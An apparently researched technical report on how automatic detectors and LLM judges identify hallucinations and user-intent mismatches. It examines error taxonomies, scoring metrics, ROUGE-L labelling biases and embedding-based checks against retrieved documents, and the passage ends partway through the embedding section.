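# Automated detection of hallucination and user-intent mismatch in generated text: how accurate the judges are and why errors escape them

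## What counts as an error, and how a detector is scored

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Chatbots, search assistants and summarising tools run on such models. Their prose is fluent whether or not the content is right, so mistakes are rarely obvious from the writing itself. Researchers call many of these mistakes hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to psychology, where it means an unreal perception that feels real. People cannot check all of this text by hand, so they leave some of the checking to detectors, which are automatic methods that mark an output as faulty or give it a score for being faulty. Any claim about how well a detector works depends on what its testers counted as a fault.

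### Three questions about one answer

One can ask whether an output is true, whether the source text supports it, and whether it does what the user asked. The source text is the document or retrieved passages that the output should be based on.

Suppose a traveller types: "Name two capital cities on the Danube and the sea it flows into." A search step retrieves this passage for the model: "The Danube rises in Germany's Black Forest and flows into the Black Sea. On the way it passes Vienna, Bratislava and Prague." The passage is wrong about Prague, which lies on the Vltava. The model can still give a sound answer: "Vienna and Bratislava lie on the Danube, which flows into the Black Sea." Each of the following answers fails exactly one test.

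- "Vienna and Prague lie on the Danube, which flows into the Black Sea." The passage supports this and it answers the question, but it is false.
- "Vienna and Budapest lie on the Danube, which flows into the Black Sea." This is true and answers the question, but the passage never mentions Budapest.
- "Vienna and Bratislava lie on the Danube, which rises in the Black Forest." This is true and the passage supports it, but the traveller wanted the sea and got the spring.

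A hallucination is generated content that is false, or that the supplied source contradicts or does not support. The Prague and Budapest answers both qualify. A user-intent mismatch is a response that leaves out, changes or invents part of the request, whether or not its statements are true. The Black Forest answer is an example.

The Budapest answer counts as an error even though correct outside information can make a text more useful, as Ji and colleagues concede. They note that most of the literature treats such information with caution because the source offers no way to verify it. A reader who has only the passage cannot tell whether Budapest is correct or the model made it up.

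Truth and support from the source can conflict. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news item that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is faithful to the news item but false, and correcting the title to "1989" makes the summary true but unfaithful.

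### The category schemes, and where they disagree

Researchers have classified these errors in several ways. Ji and colleagues classify them only by how they relate to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source gives 2019 as the year an Ebola vaccine was approved and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

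*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into factuality errors and faithfulness errors. Factuality errors conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified. Faithfulness errors depart from the user's instruction, the supplied context, or the output's own logic. In the survey's example of a departure from the instruction, a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish instead replies that the capital is Paris.

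Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use three classes of error in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*. Input-conflicting content deviates from the user's instruction or the material the user supplied. Context-conflicting content clashes with something the model wrote earlier. Fact-conflicting content contradicts established knowledge or cannot be verified by it. Huang and colleagues instead use "context" to mean the supplied passage.

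The words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" changed meaning too. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, kept both terms but moved the line between them. In their usage intrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the input, which includes anything the input fails to support, and extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the model's training data. Applied to the Danube answers, the four sets of definitions give this:

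| Answer | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague (false) | Not a hallucination | Factuality | Fact-conflicting | Not a hallucination |
| Budapest (unsupported) | Extrinsic | Faithfulness | Input-conflicting | Intrinsic |
| Black Forest (off target) | Not a hallucination | Faithfulness | Input-conflicting | No clear place |

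The sentence in the Budapest row is extrinsic under the 2022 definitions and intrinsic under the 2025 ones, so two papers that each report a rate of "extrinsic hallucination" may have counted different kinds of error.

The schemes also differ on outdated knowledge. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked after the Paris Games which Summer Olympics was the most recent, it answers Tokyo. They do not count this as a hallucination, because the answer matches the model's training data, but a scheme that tests for truth would count it as an error.

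Omissions are also hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues treat incompleteness as separate from hallucination, as when a reply announces four steps for changing a tyre and describes only two. If the Danube answer had stopped after the two capitals, they would presumably have classed it as incomplete, though it would have helped the traveller no more than the mention of the Black Forest did. *HAD* (2025), which has eleven categories, instead counts any unmet requirement of format, length, subject or tone as a faithfulness hallucination. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) argues that the faithfulness–factuality split itself confuses the source of an error with the standard used to judge it.

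*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination published between 2019 and 2024. Faithfulness to the input was by far the most common criterion. Only seven papers checked outputs against outside knowledge, and in 11 the surveyors could not tell what the annotators had checked against.

### What each kind of detector looks at

A detector can test an output only against the material its designers feed it.

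Word-overlap metrics, of which ROUGE and BLEU are the best known, count the words or short word sequences that an output shares with the source text or with a reference answer that the testers know to be correct. Embedding similarity compares the same texts, but a model first turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related content lie close together. The score is how close the two vectors are. Both are surface-similarity metrics, which measure resemblance and do not check whether a claim holds. For example, the Prague answer shares 12 of its 13 words with the sound one despite its error.

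Entailment models, which are classifiers that estimate whether one text follows from another, come closer to checking an output against its source. They are trained on pairs of texts, a premise and a hypothesis that the premise entails, contradicts or leaves undetermined. A detector uses the source text as the premise and the output as the hypothesis, and flags the output if the probability of entailment is low. A model that works well should flag the Budapest answer, because the Danube passage leaves it undetermined. It should pass the Prague answer, which follows from the passage, and also the Black Forest answer, because the model's input doesn't include the traveller's request.

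Entailment is also not quite the same as support. Ji and colleagues give the example of the premise "Putin is president" and the hypothesis "Putin is U.S. president". An entailment dataset might label the pair as undetermined or even as entailed, but for faithfulness the added "U.S." is a hallucination. Huang and colleagues report that entailment models are usually trained on pairs much shorter than the documents a detector must handle. One remedy is to split the document into sentences, score the pairs separately and combine the scores.

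Uncertainty signals need no outside text. Some use the probabilities that the generating model assigned to its own words; others sample several answers to the same request and measure how much they disagree. Both assume that a model is less certain when it makes something up. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 such signals on four benchmarks and found that the link to hallucination was often weak and varied widely between tasks and models. They used three small open models from 2023 (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2), so the result is weak evidence about the largest current systems. The underlying problem seems general, though, because a model can repeat a falsehood with high confidence if it appeared many times in the training data.

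Judges are language models prompted to assess another model's output. A judge can receive the output alone or together with the source text, a reference answer, the user's request or all three. It can return a yes or no, a grade or a written explanation. This flexibility makes judges the obvious choice for testing user intent, but a judge's reported score is incomplete without a description of what was in the prompt.

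Methods that take such different inputs may disagree. Qi and colleagues report that existing metrics often correlate only weakly with one another, and that how reliable a model appears can depend more on the metric than on the model.

### One detector, two error rates

To score a detector, researchers run it on outputs that people have already labelled as faulty or sound. Errors are the positive class throughout this report, so a "hit" is a faulty output that the detector flags. Some papers use sound outputs as the positive class instead, which can change the scores a great deal.

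Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. If a detector with a recall of 0.70 and a false alarm rate of 0.07 checks 1,000 outputs, it flags 70% of the real errors and 7% of the sound outputs.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 outputs, 50 of which contain an error. It catches 35 of the 50 and misses 15. It also flags 7% of the 950 sound outputs, which is 66 or 67. Of the about 101 outputs it flags, 35 contain an error. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that contain an error, is therefore about 34%.

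If 300 are faulty, the same detector catches 210, misses 90, and raises 49 false alarms among the 700 sound outputs. Now 210 of its 259 alarms are right, or about 81%. The share is higher because there are more errors to catch and fewer sound outputs to flag by mistake, not because the detector has improved.

Both error rates are plausible. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) found faults in 31.4% of 800 exchanges from real 2023 chats, which is close to the higher rate. A more reliable model or an easier task would bring the rate closer to the lower one.

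Several other measures build on these counts.

| Measure | 50 faulty | 300 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False alarm rate | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Precision | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Kappa | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.815 | 0.815 |
| AUROC | 0.815 | 0.815 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low if either one is low, and it does not count the sound outputs that the detector correctly passed. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for the faulty class and the F1 for the sound class.

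Plain accuracy is the share of all outputs that the detector classifies correctly. In the table, it moves in the opposite direction from F1. It can also be misleading, because a program that never flags anything would score 0.95 in the 50-error case, higher than the real detector.

Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). In the 50-error case, the detector and the human labels agree on about 92% of outputs. Two labellers who flagged outputs at random, but at the same rates, would agree on about 86%, so kappa is 0.42. Researchers mainly use kappa to compare human annotators with each other.

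Balanced accuracy averages the share of errors flagged (0.70) and the share of sound outputs passed (0.93). Because each share covers only one class, the proportion of outputs that contain errors does not affect the weight of either share in the average.

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random faulty output as more suspect than a random sound one, and 0.5 is chance. It suits detectors that produce a graded score because it covers every possible threshold for flagging an output. If ties count as half, the AUROC of a detector that outputs only yes or no equals its balanced accuracy. A high AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold, and there may be too many false alarms to tolerate at any given threshold.

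So the same detector may have an F1 of 0.75 on one dataset and 0.46 on another. Precision, F1, macro-F1, plain accuracy and kappa are comparable only between datasets with similar error rates. Recall, false alarm rate, balanced accuracy and AUROC are better suited to comparing datasets with different error rates, but only if the errors in both are equally hard to spot. Errors that a model wrote on request may differ from those that occur naturally.

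The choice of measure can decide which judge looks best. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two unnamed judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which contain safety violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the sound responses, while judge B catches 57% and passes 92%. Judge B scores higher on F1, macro-F1 and plain accuracy. Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75, and Collot and colleagues think it is the right choice.

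Their argument concerns judges used to compare how often different models misbehave. The rate such a judge reports is recall × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate). If one model errs in 5% of its outputs and another in 30%, the detector from the worked example would report about 10% and 26%, so a true gap of 25 points shrinks to about 16. The shrinkage factor is recall minus false alarm rate, here 0.63, and ranking judges by balanced accuracy gives exactly the same order as ranking them by this factor. In 75.2% of 100,000 simulated comparisons, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best, against 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

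That decides which judge is better for ranking models, but someone who has to read every alarm might choose differently. Judge A's alarms are right 32% of the time and judge B's 41%, so an office with little time for checking might sensibly prefer B, even though it misses more errors.

### The yardstick is human, and it bends

All these figures compare a detector's output with labels, which normally come from people. Schmidtová and colleagues call human evaluation the field's gold standard but show that little is known about much of it. Of the 64 evaluations they surveyed, 27 did not report how well annotators agreed. Among the rest, 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and only two low. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that low agreement is rare here because studies that found it did not report it. Even careful annotators may disagree if the definition is vague or the text allows two readings.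 On the real chats of Ren and colleagues, three trained annotators reached a kappa of only 0.591.

Sometimes a model produces the labels with no person involved. In the study by Agnimo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, supplied the verdicts for three of the four tasks. Scoring a detector against such labels measures its agreement with another detector.

Wrong labels distort a detector's scores more than one might expect, especially when errors are rare. For example, a perfect detector might be scored against annotators who mislabel 5% of outputs at random, both faulty and sound. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contain real errors, the annotators correctly mark 47 or 48 of them as faulty, but also mark about as many sound outputs as faulty. The detector flags only the 50 real errors, so its measured recall is 0.50. With 300 real errors, its measured recall would be 0.89. Balanced accuracy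 doesn't depend on the error rate when the labels are correct, but with these labels it rises from 0.75 to 0.93. Wrong labels can also inflate scores, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the annotators will score better than it should.

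## Word overlap as a test of truth in short question answering

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers who test detectors on question answering have often used a program to label the answers. Datasets of trivia or search questions come with a reference answer for each question. The program compares a model's answer with the reference and labels it a hallucination if the two have too few words in common. Hallucination here means a false answer, which in practice means one that disagrees with the reference. A common measure of overlap is ROUGE-L, which was introduced in 2004 to rate summaries.

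### How ROUGE-L scores an answer

ROUGE-L is computed from the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. Precision is the length of this subsequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Researchers usually report their F1. Precision and recall here describe shared words, whereas a detector's precision and recall describe flagged errors.

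Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, and others adopted the rule. A few invented answers about a treaty signed in 1848 show how this rule works.

| Reference | Answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty was signed in 1848 | The treaty was signed in 1849 (false) | 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.83 | Correct |
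| The treaty was signed in 1848 | 1848 (true) | 1 | 1/1 | 1/6 | 0.29 | Hallucination |
| 1848 | It was signed in 1848 (true) | 1 | 1/5 | 1/1 | 0.33 | Correct |
| 1848 | The treaty was signed in 1848 (true) | 1 | 1/6 | 1/1 | 0.29 | Hallucination |

ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight, although only the year answers the question. An answer with the wrong year passes because its other five words match.

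The last two rows are closer to real datasets, where references are often a word or two. If an answer of *n* words contains the whole reference of *m* words, the F1 is 2*m* ÷ (*m* + *n*). This is above 0.3 only if *n* is less than about 5.7 times *m*. With a one-word reference, any answer longer than five words therefore gets the label "hallucination", whether or not it is true.

The rule made more sense for older systems. As Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, researchers used to train question-answering systems on the dataset itself, so the answers took the same form as the references. A chat model that has seen no examples often replies in a full sentence instead.

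The threshold also varied between papers. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) set it at 0.5. *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) used 0.3 but also tested values from 0.1 to 1.0, and its detector outperformed its rivals throughout that range. Testing several thresholds is worthwhile, but it cannot remove the dependence on length. Even at 0.1, every answer of more than 18 words is marked wrong when the reference is a single word.

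### Two hundred answers checked by people

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested the rule in *The Illusion of Progress*. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer 3,610 real Google queries from the dataset NQ-Open, 3,842 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,150 questions from SQuAD, whose questions and answers tend to be longer. The prompt contained the question and an instruction to be as brief as possible. In one of two settings, it also included five example answers.

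Each answer had one label from ROUGE-L, with the 0.3 threshold, and another from a judge, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o-mini. The judge received the question, the reference and the answer, and replied "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, although a refusal makes no false claim.

ROUGE-L marked far fewer answers as correct than the judge did. Without examples in the prompt, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open as correct, and the judge marked 39.0%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 29.0% and 64.8%.

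To find out which labels were better, three people independently assessed 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. They agreed well (kappa 0.799). Janiak and colleagues give only rates for the two methods, but these all fit a sample of 70 faulty and 130 sound answers, so the counts below are based on that split.

| | GPT-4o-mini judge | ROUGE-L, 0.3 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged, of 70 | 67 | 67 |
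| Sound answers flagged, of 130 | 24 | 100 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| False alarm rate | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Precision | 0.736 | 0.401 |
| F1 | 0.832 | 0.565 |
| Kappa with the human labels | 0.723 | 0.142 |

The two methods caught the same number of errors and differed only in how they judged correct answers. So false answers that pass because they share words with the reference, like the wrong treaty date, were rare in this sample, while ROUGE-L rejected correct answers very often. Janiak and colleagues name length as the most frequent cause. In their example, the reference is "1813" and the model replies that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and that it appeared in 1813. Synonyms also cause false alarms, because an answer like "elevation" shares no word with the reference "relief", though either is a fair answer to what a topographic map shows. Their example of a missed error is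 "23 episodes", which scores 0.5 although the reference has 24.

Janiak and colleagues write in their discussion that ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations, whereas their table of these results shows low precision and high recall. The table makes sense if hallucinations are the positive class. If correct answers were the positive class, a recall of 0.957 would mean that ROUGE-L accepted nearly all of them, but it accepted far too few of Mistral's answers for that to be true. The abstract of the published version also reports high recall and extremely low precision for ROUGE.

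The researchers selected the 200 answers for conflict between ROUGE-L and the judge, so the rates in the table describe a deliberately difficult set, not a random sample. An appendix describes all 200 as conflicts, but the two methods must have agreed on at least 64 of them, because each caught 67 of the same 70 errors. On Mistral's full set of answers, measured against the judge's labels, ROUGE-L had a precision of 0.629 and an F1 of 0.757, averaged over the three datasets.

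### Detectors that need no reference

ROUGE-L needs a reference answer, so it cannot check a chatbot's reply to a new question outside a test. Researchers in this field have mainly used it to label test answers, and they then use those labels to score detectors that work without a reference. Janiak and colleagues re-scored six of these detectors, including three well-known ones.

Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty, and a high value is supposed to be a sign that the answer may be wrong. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens (words or word fragments), or exp(−(1/*L*) Σ log *p*ᵢ) for an answer of *L* tokens. Perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token had a probability of 0.1.

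One weakness of such measures is that they respond to wording as well as content. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, deals with this in three steps:

1. The model samples several answers to the same question.
2. An entailment model compares them in pairs, and two answers go into one group if each follows from the other.
3. The probabilities within each group are added up, and the detector computes the entropy over the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*.

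Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and the answers "Paris", "Rome" and "London" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, it is grouped with the first because they mean the same thing. The probabilities are then 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues found that OPT, a 30-billion-parameter model from 2022, gave an average of 3.89 different answers to TriviaQA questions it got wrong and 1.89 to those it got right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 when the 0.3 rule was used to label answers as correct or incorrect.

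EigenScore, from Chen and colleagues, also compares several sampled answers, but it uses the model's internal activations. For each answer, it takes the activation vector from a middle layer at the last token. It then computes the covariance matrix of these vectors, whose eigenvalues measure how far they spread in independent directions. The score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, (1/*K*) Σ log *λ*ᵢ for *K* answers. When all the answers mean much the same, most eigenvalues are close to zero and the score is low.

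The next table gives AUROC values on NQ-Open, without examples in the prompt. Neighbouring columns differ only in the labels used. Effective rank, which Janiak and colleagues adapted, measures the spread of internal activations. Answer length is a baseline.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
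| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

The largest drop reported in the abstract, 45.9%, is for perplexity on Mistral, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower number. Measured from the starting value, as a reader would expect, the drop is 31%. Neither percentage accounts for the fact that chance is 0.5. Perplexity's lead over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

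Some detectors scored higher under the judge's labels. On TriviaQA with Llama, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 and perplexity from 0.733 to 0.789. The large drops were mostly with Mistral, whose answers ROUGE-L rejected more often. When the prompt included five example answers to show the expected format, semantic entropy's average for Mistral fell much less, from 0.750 to 0.732, but perplexity's still fell from 0.777 to 0.635.

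When answers were labelled with ROUGE-L, effective rank looked like the best of the six detectors on NQ-Open for both models. Janiak and colleagues now present it as a negative result and an example of how ROUGE can mislead researchers developing methods.

### Why counting words scored 0.93

The answer-length baseline ignores content and treats longer answers as more suspect. Under ROUGE-L labels, it beat all six detectors on average for both models. Once an answer contains the reference, each extra word lowers its F1 score, so length predicts the ROUGE-L label. For the same reason, a detector whose score rises with length looks more accurate than it is. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Semantic entropy's correlation was lower, at 0.44 and 0.63, and its performance also fell less when the labels changed.

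Santilli and colleagues prove the general point. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled sound that really are sound, and *b* the share of answers labelled faulty that really are faulty. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their result simplifies to

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (*a* + *b* − 1).

Random labelling errors therefore shrink the distance between each detector's AUROC and 0.5 by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged as long as the factor is positive. On the 200 human-checked answers, the factor is about 0.31 for ROUGE-L and 0.71 for the judge. With random errors, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would measure 0.59 under ROUGE-L labels and 0.71 under the judge's. The selection of the 200 answers exaggerates that gap, but ROUGE-L's many mistakes should still have made detectors look worse. Most looked better instead,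 which suggests that the mistakes and the detector scores had a common cause.

Length bias explains perplexity's result less well. For Mistral, perplexity was negatively correlated with answer length (−0.42), so longer answers tended to look *less* suspect. The bias should therefore have lowered perplexity's AUROC under ROUGE-L labels. The evaluation may have reversed the score wherever this gave a better result, since no AUROC in the paper's tables is below 0.5. If so, the AUROC of 0.852 came from treating low perplexity as the warning sign, the opposite of what the method assumes.

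Janiak and colleagues also tested the effect of length by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition adds no information and makes nothing false, but it lowers ROUGE-L. Against the reference "1848", "It was signed in 1848" scores 0.33, and the same sentence written twice scores 0.18. On NQ-Open, the detector's AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. After four repetitions, it rose from 0.842 to 0.948 on SQuAD and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. The paper does not name the detector, though the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity. An evaluation whose results improve this much when answers repeat themselves is not measuring the detection of falsehoods.

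Length may still carry some information about whether an answer is correct. By the judge's labels, wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length. Janiak and colleagues suggest that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, and that a first mistake leads to others. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, ahead of EigenScore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635). But their claim that length can "rival or exceed" semantic entropy is too strong. Semantic entropy had a higher average AUROC than average length for both models, at 0.732 against 0.713 for Mistral and 0.773 against 0.721 for Llama. The best length measure for Llama, the variation in length between samples, reached 0.751.

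Santilli and colleagues found answer length less informative. They tested eight uncertainty measures on four datasets and four small models, and length ranked last when judges supplied the labels. Their prompt asked for a single brief but complete sentence, which probably left length less room to vary. How well length predicts whether an answer is true seems to depend on how the user asks the question.

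### BLEU and BERTScore do no better

BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises outputs that are too short. BERTScore compares token embeddings instead of requiring exact matches, which should in principle help with synonyms. It pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text and computes precision, recall and F1 from the similarities.

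Janiak and colleagues compared both with the judge's labels, again without examples in the prompt. The figures are averages over the three datasets.

| Score | Llama: AUROC | Precision | Recall | Mistral: AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.878 | 0.728 | 0.926 | 0.825 | 0.629 | 0.971 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.609 | 0.934 | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.990 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.539 | 0.982 | 0.682 | 0.573 | 0.996 |

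ROUGE-L, the metric the paper mainly criticizes, is the best of the three. BLEU's high recall is worthless because BLEU flags almost every answer. According to the judge, Llama answered wrongly or refused about 54% of the time, and Mistral about 57%. Flagging every answer would give exactly these figures for precision, and BLEU's precision is no higher. A one-word reference contains no sequences of two, three or four words, so BLEU has very little to match.

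BERTScore's results depend heavily on the threshold. Santilli and colleagues chose 0.8 because it agreed best with human labels. They found that the best thresholds for word-overlap and embedding scores vary with the task and the length of the answers. A badly chosen threshold can give nearly every answer the same label.

They did find one version of ROUGE-L that agreed with people's judgments fairly well. It uses recall alone and requires the whole reference to appear in the answer, so extra words don't lower the score. If the reference for the treaty question is "1848", any answer containing that date would pass, however long it is. "1846, 1847 or 1848" would also pass, so a model could score well by listing several guesses without knowing the date. The next section covers similar problems that arise when embeddings are used to compare an answer with retrieved documents instead of a reference.

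### The new yardstick is also a model

Janiak and colleagues replaced one automatic labeller, ROUGE-L, with another, GPT-4o-mini. If GPT-4o-mini has its own biases, the lower AUROC values could be as misleading as the higher ones. In their human check, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people more closely (kappa 0.723) than ROUGE-L did (0.142), which is a reasonable basis for preferring it. But the check covers one model and one dataset, the sample was selected for conflict, and GPT-4o-mini still flagged 24 of 130 sound answers. If those false alarms fall mainly on long answers, some of the length bias remains.

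Santilli and colleagues provide better evidence, because they drew 450 Qwen2.5 7B answers at random from three datasets and collected four human labels for each. Of the seven labelling methods they tested, the two that agreed best with people were the larger Qwen2.5 72B, prompted to act as a judge, and AlignScore, a much smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. A different judge therefore outperformed word overlap on a fairer sample. They still advise checking any judge against people before using it on a new task. They also warn against using the same model as judge and as part of the detector, since its mistakes could then inflate the detector's score.

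Both human studies depend on the reference answers being correct. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators to ignore what they knew and decide only whether the answer meant the same as the reference, so an outdated reference would mislead both the annotators and the judge. The judges also had an easier task than a detector in everyday use, because they could see the reference answer. The F1 of 0.832 comes from a small 2024 model that was given the reference, so it is weak evidence of how well a current judge can spot a false answer without one.

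### The same detectors on newer models

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Every detector was run on the same answers, which GPT-4o-mini again labelled. The table gives the range of AUROC values across the four models. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise false answers from the model's internal activations.

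| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | Average of all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76–0.91 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71–0.79 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.58–0.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.73–0.80 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.61–0.65 |
| SAPLMA | 0.83–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.73–0.78 |

TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, which a model can repeat with confidence, so the first three detectors have little uncertainty to detect. SAPLMA does much better there, but unlike the others, it had the advantage of training on the judge's labels for the same dataset.

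Even these modest values may overstate the detectors' performance, because Li and colleagues used the test data to choose the direction of each score. A detector that scored 0.45, worse than chance, would therefore appear as 0.55. For perplexity on TruthfulQA with the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.64, which includes the chance level of 0.5.

Li and colleagues found that perplexity, which needs no extra samples, outperformed semantic entropy on average for all four models. In a separate timing test on up to 100 examples, semantic entropy took about 444 seconds and perplexity took 4.5. Janiak and colleagues found instead that semantic entropy outperformed perplexity for Mistral. Newer models don't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA with labels from GPT-4o-mini. For that model, Janiak and colleagues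 measured 0.789 for perplexity and 0.832 for semantic entropy, while Li and colleagues measured 0.910 and 0.709.

Li and colleagues excluded refusals, but that can hardly explain the gap, because Llama refused only 39 of the 3,842 TriviaQA questions in the earlier study. They also drew five samples per question instead of ten, used their own prompts and grouped the answers with a different entailment model than Kuhn and colleagues used. Any of these differences could have made semantic entropy perform worse. OpenHalDet also has no answer-length baseline, so it can't show how much of perplexity's lead a word count would have matched.

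## Embedding similarity tested against retrieved documents

Many chatbots and search assistants look up documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A detector can check an answer against these documents when no reference answer exists. One method that needs little computation compares embeddings and flags any answer that is too far from its sources. Embeddings can place synonyms close together, which removes one of ROUGE's weaknesses, but they can also place an answer very close to a source that contradicts it.

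### What cosine similarity measures

An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. The usual way to compare two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|). It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Most encoders learn from pairs of texts by moving the vectors of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that "related" here means sharing vocabulary, topic and sentence structure, whether or not the texts are true. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both city names that fit the question "What is the capital of Australia?", so their embeddings should lie in much the same direction from the question's. Marín calls this a working hypothesis and has no formal proof.

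Two sentences that contradict each other can still have a high cosine similarity. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, where the first two depend on the topic and the third on whether the sentence contains a negation. A sentence and its negation might then have the embeddings (5, 5, 1) and (5, 5, −1), whose cosine similarity is (25 + 25 − 1) ÷ 51, or 0.96.

Real encoders can behave similarly, even though they don't represent negation in one place. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about Fulbright grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

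Embedding models have the same trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 widely used models on synthetic financial text. The models generally struggled to capture numerical details, such as the difference between "Company X's market share grew by 2%" and "Company X's market share grew by 20%".

Training can reduce the problem with negation. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) tested 60 encoders. Many placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a version with one word replaced by a synonym, but those fine-tuned on entailment data were very sensitive to negation.

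### Three scores and one threshold

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how well such comparisons detect answers that the retrieved documents do not support. The detector averages three scores, and a higher score means a more suspect answer:

1. The distance between the answer's embedding and that of the nearest retrieved document.
2. The entailment score of the answer's weakest sentence, reversed so that weak support gives a high value. The entailment model is DeBERTa-v3-large.
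3. The share of the answer's tokens that have no grounding in the documents.

Only the first is a pure embedding score, although Sinha describes the whole detector as embedding-based.

An average of 0.7 means nothing by itself, so Sinha sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses known cases to guarantee a maximum error rate on new ones. The known cases are answers that contain errors, and the aim is to catch at least 95% of new answers with errors, so the permitted share of misses, α, is 0.05.

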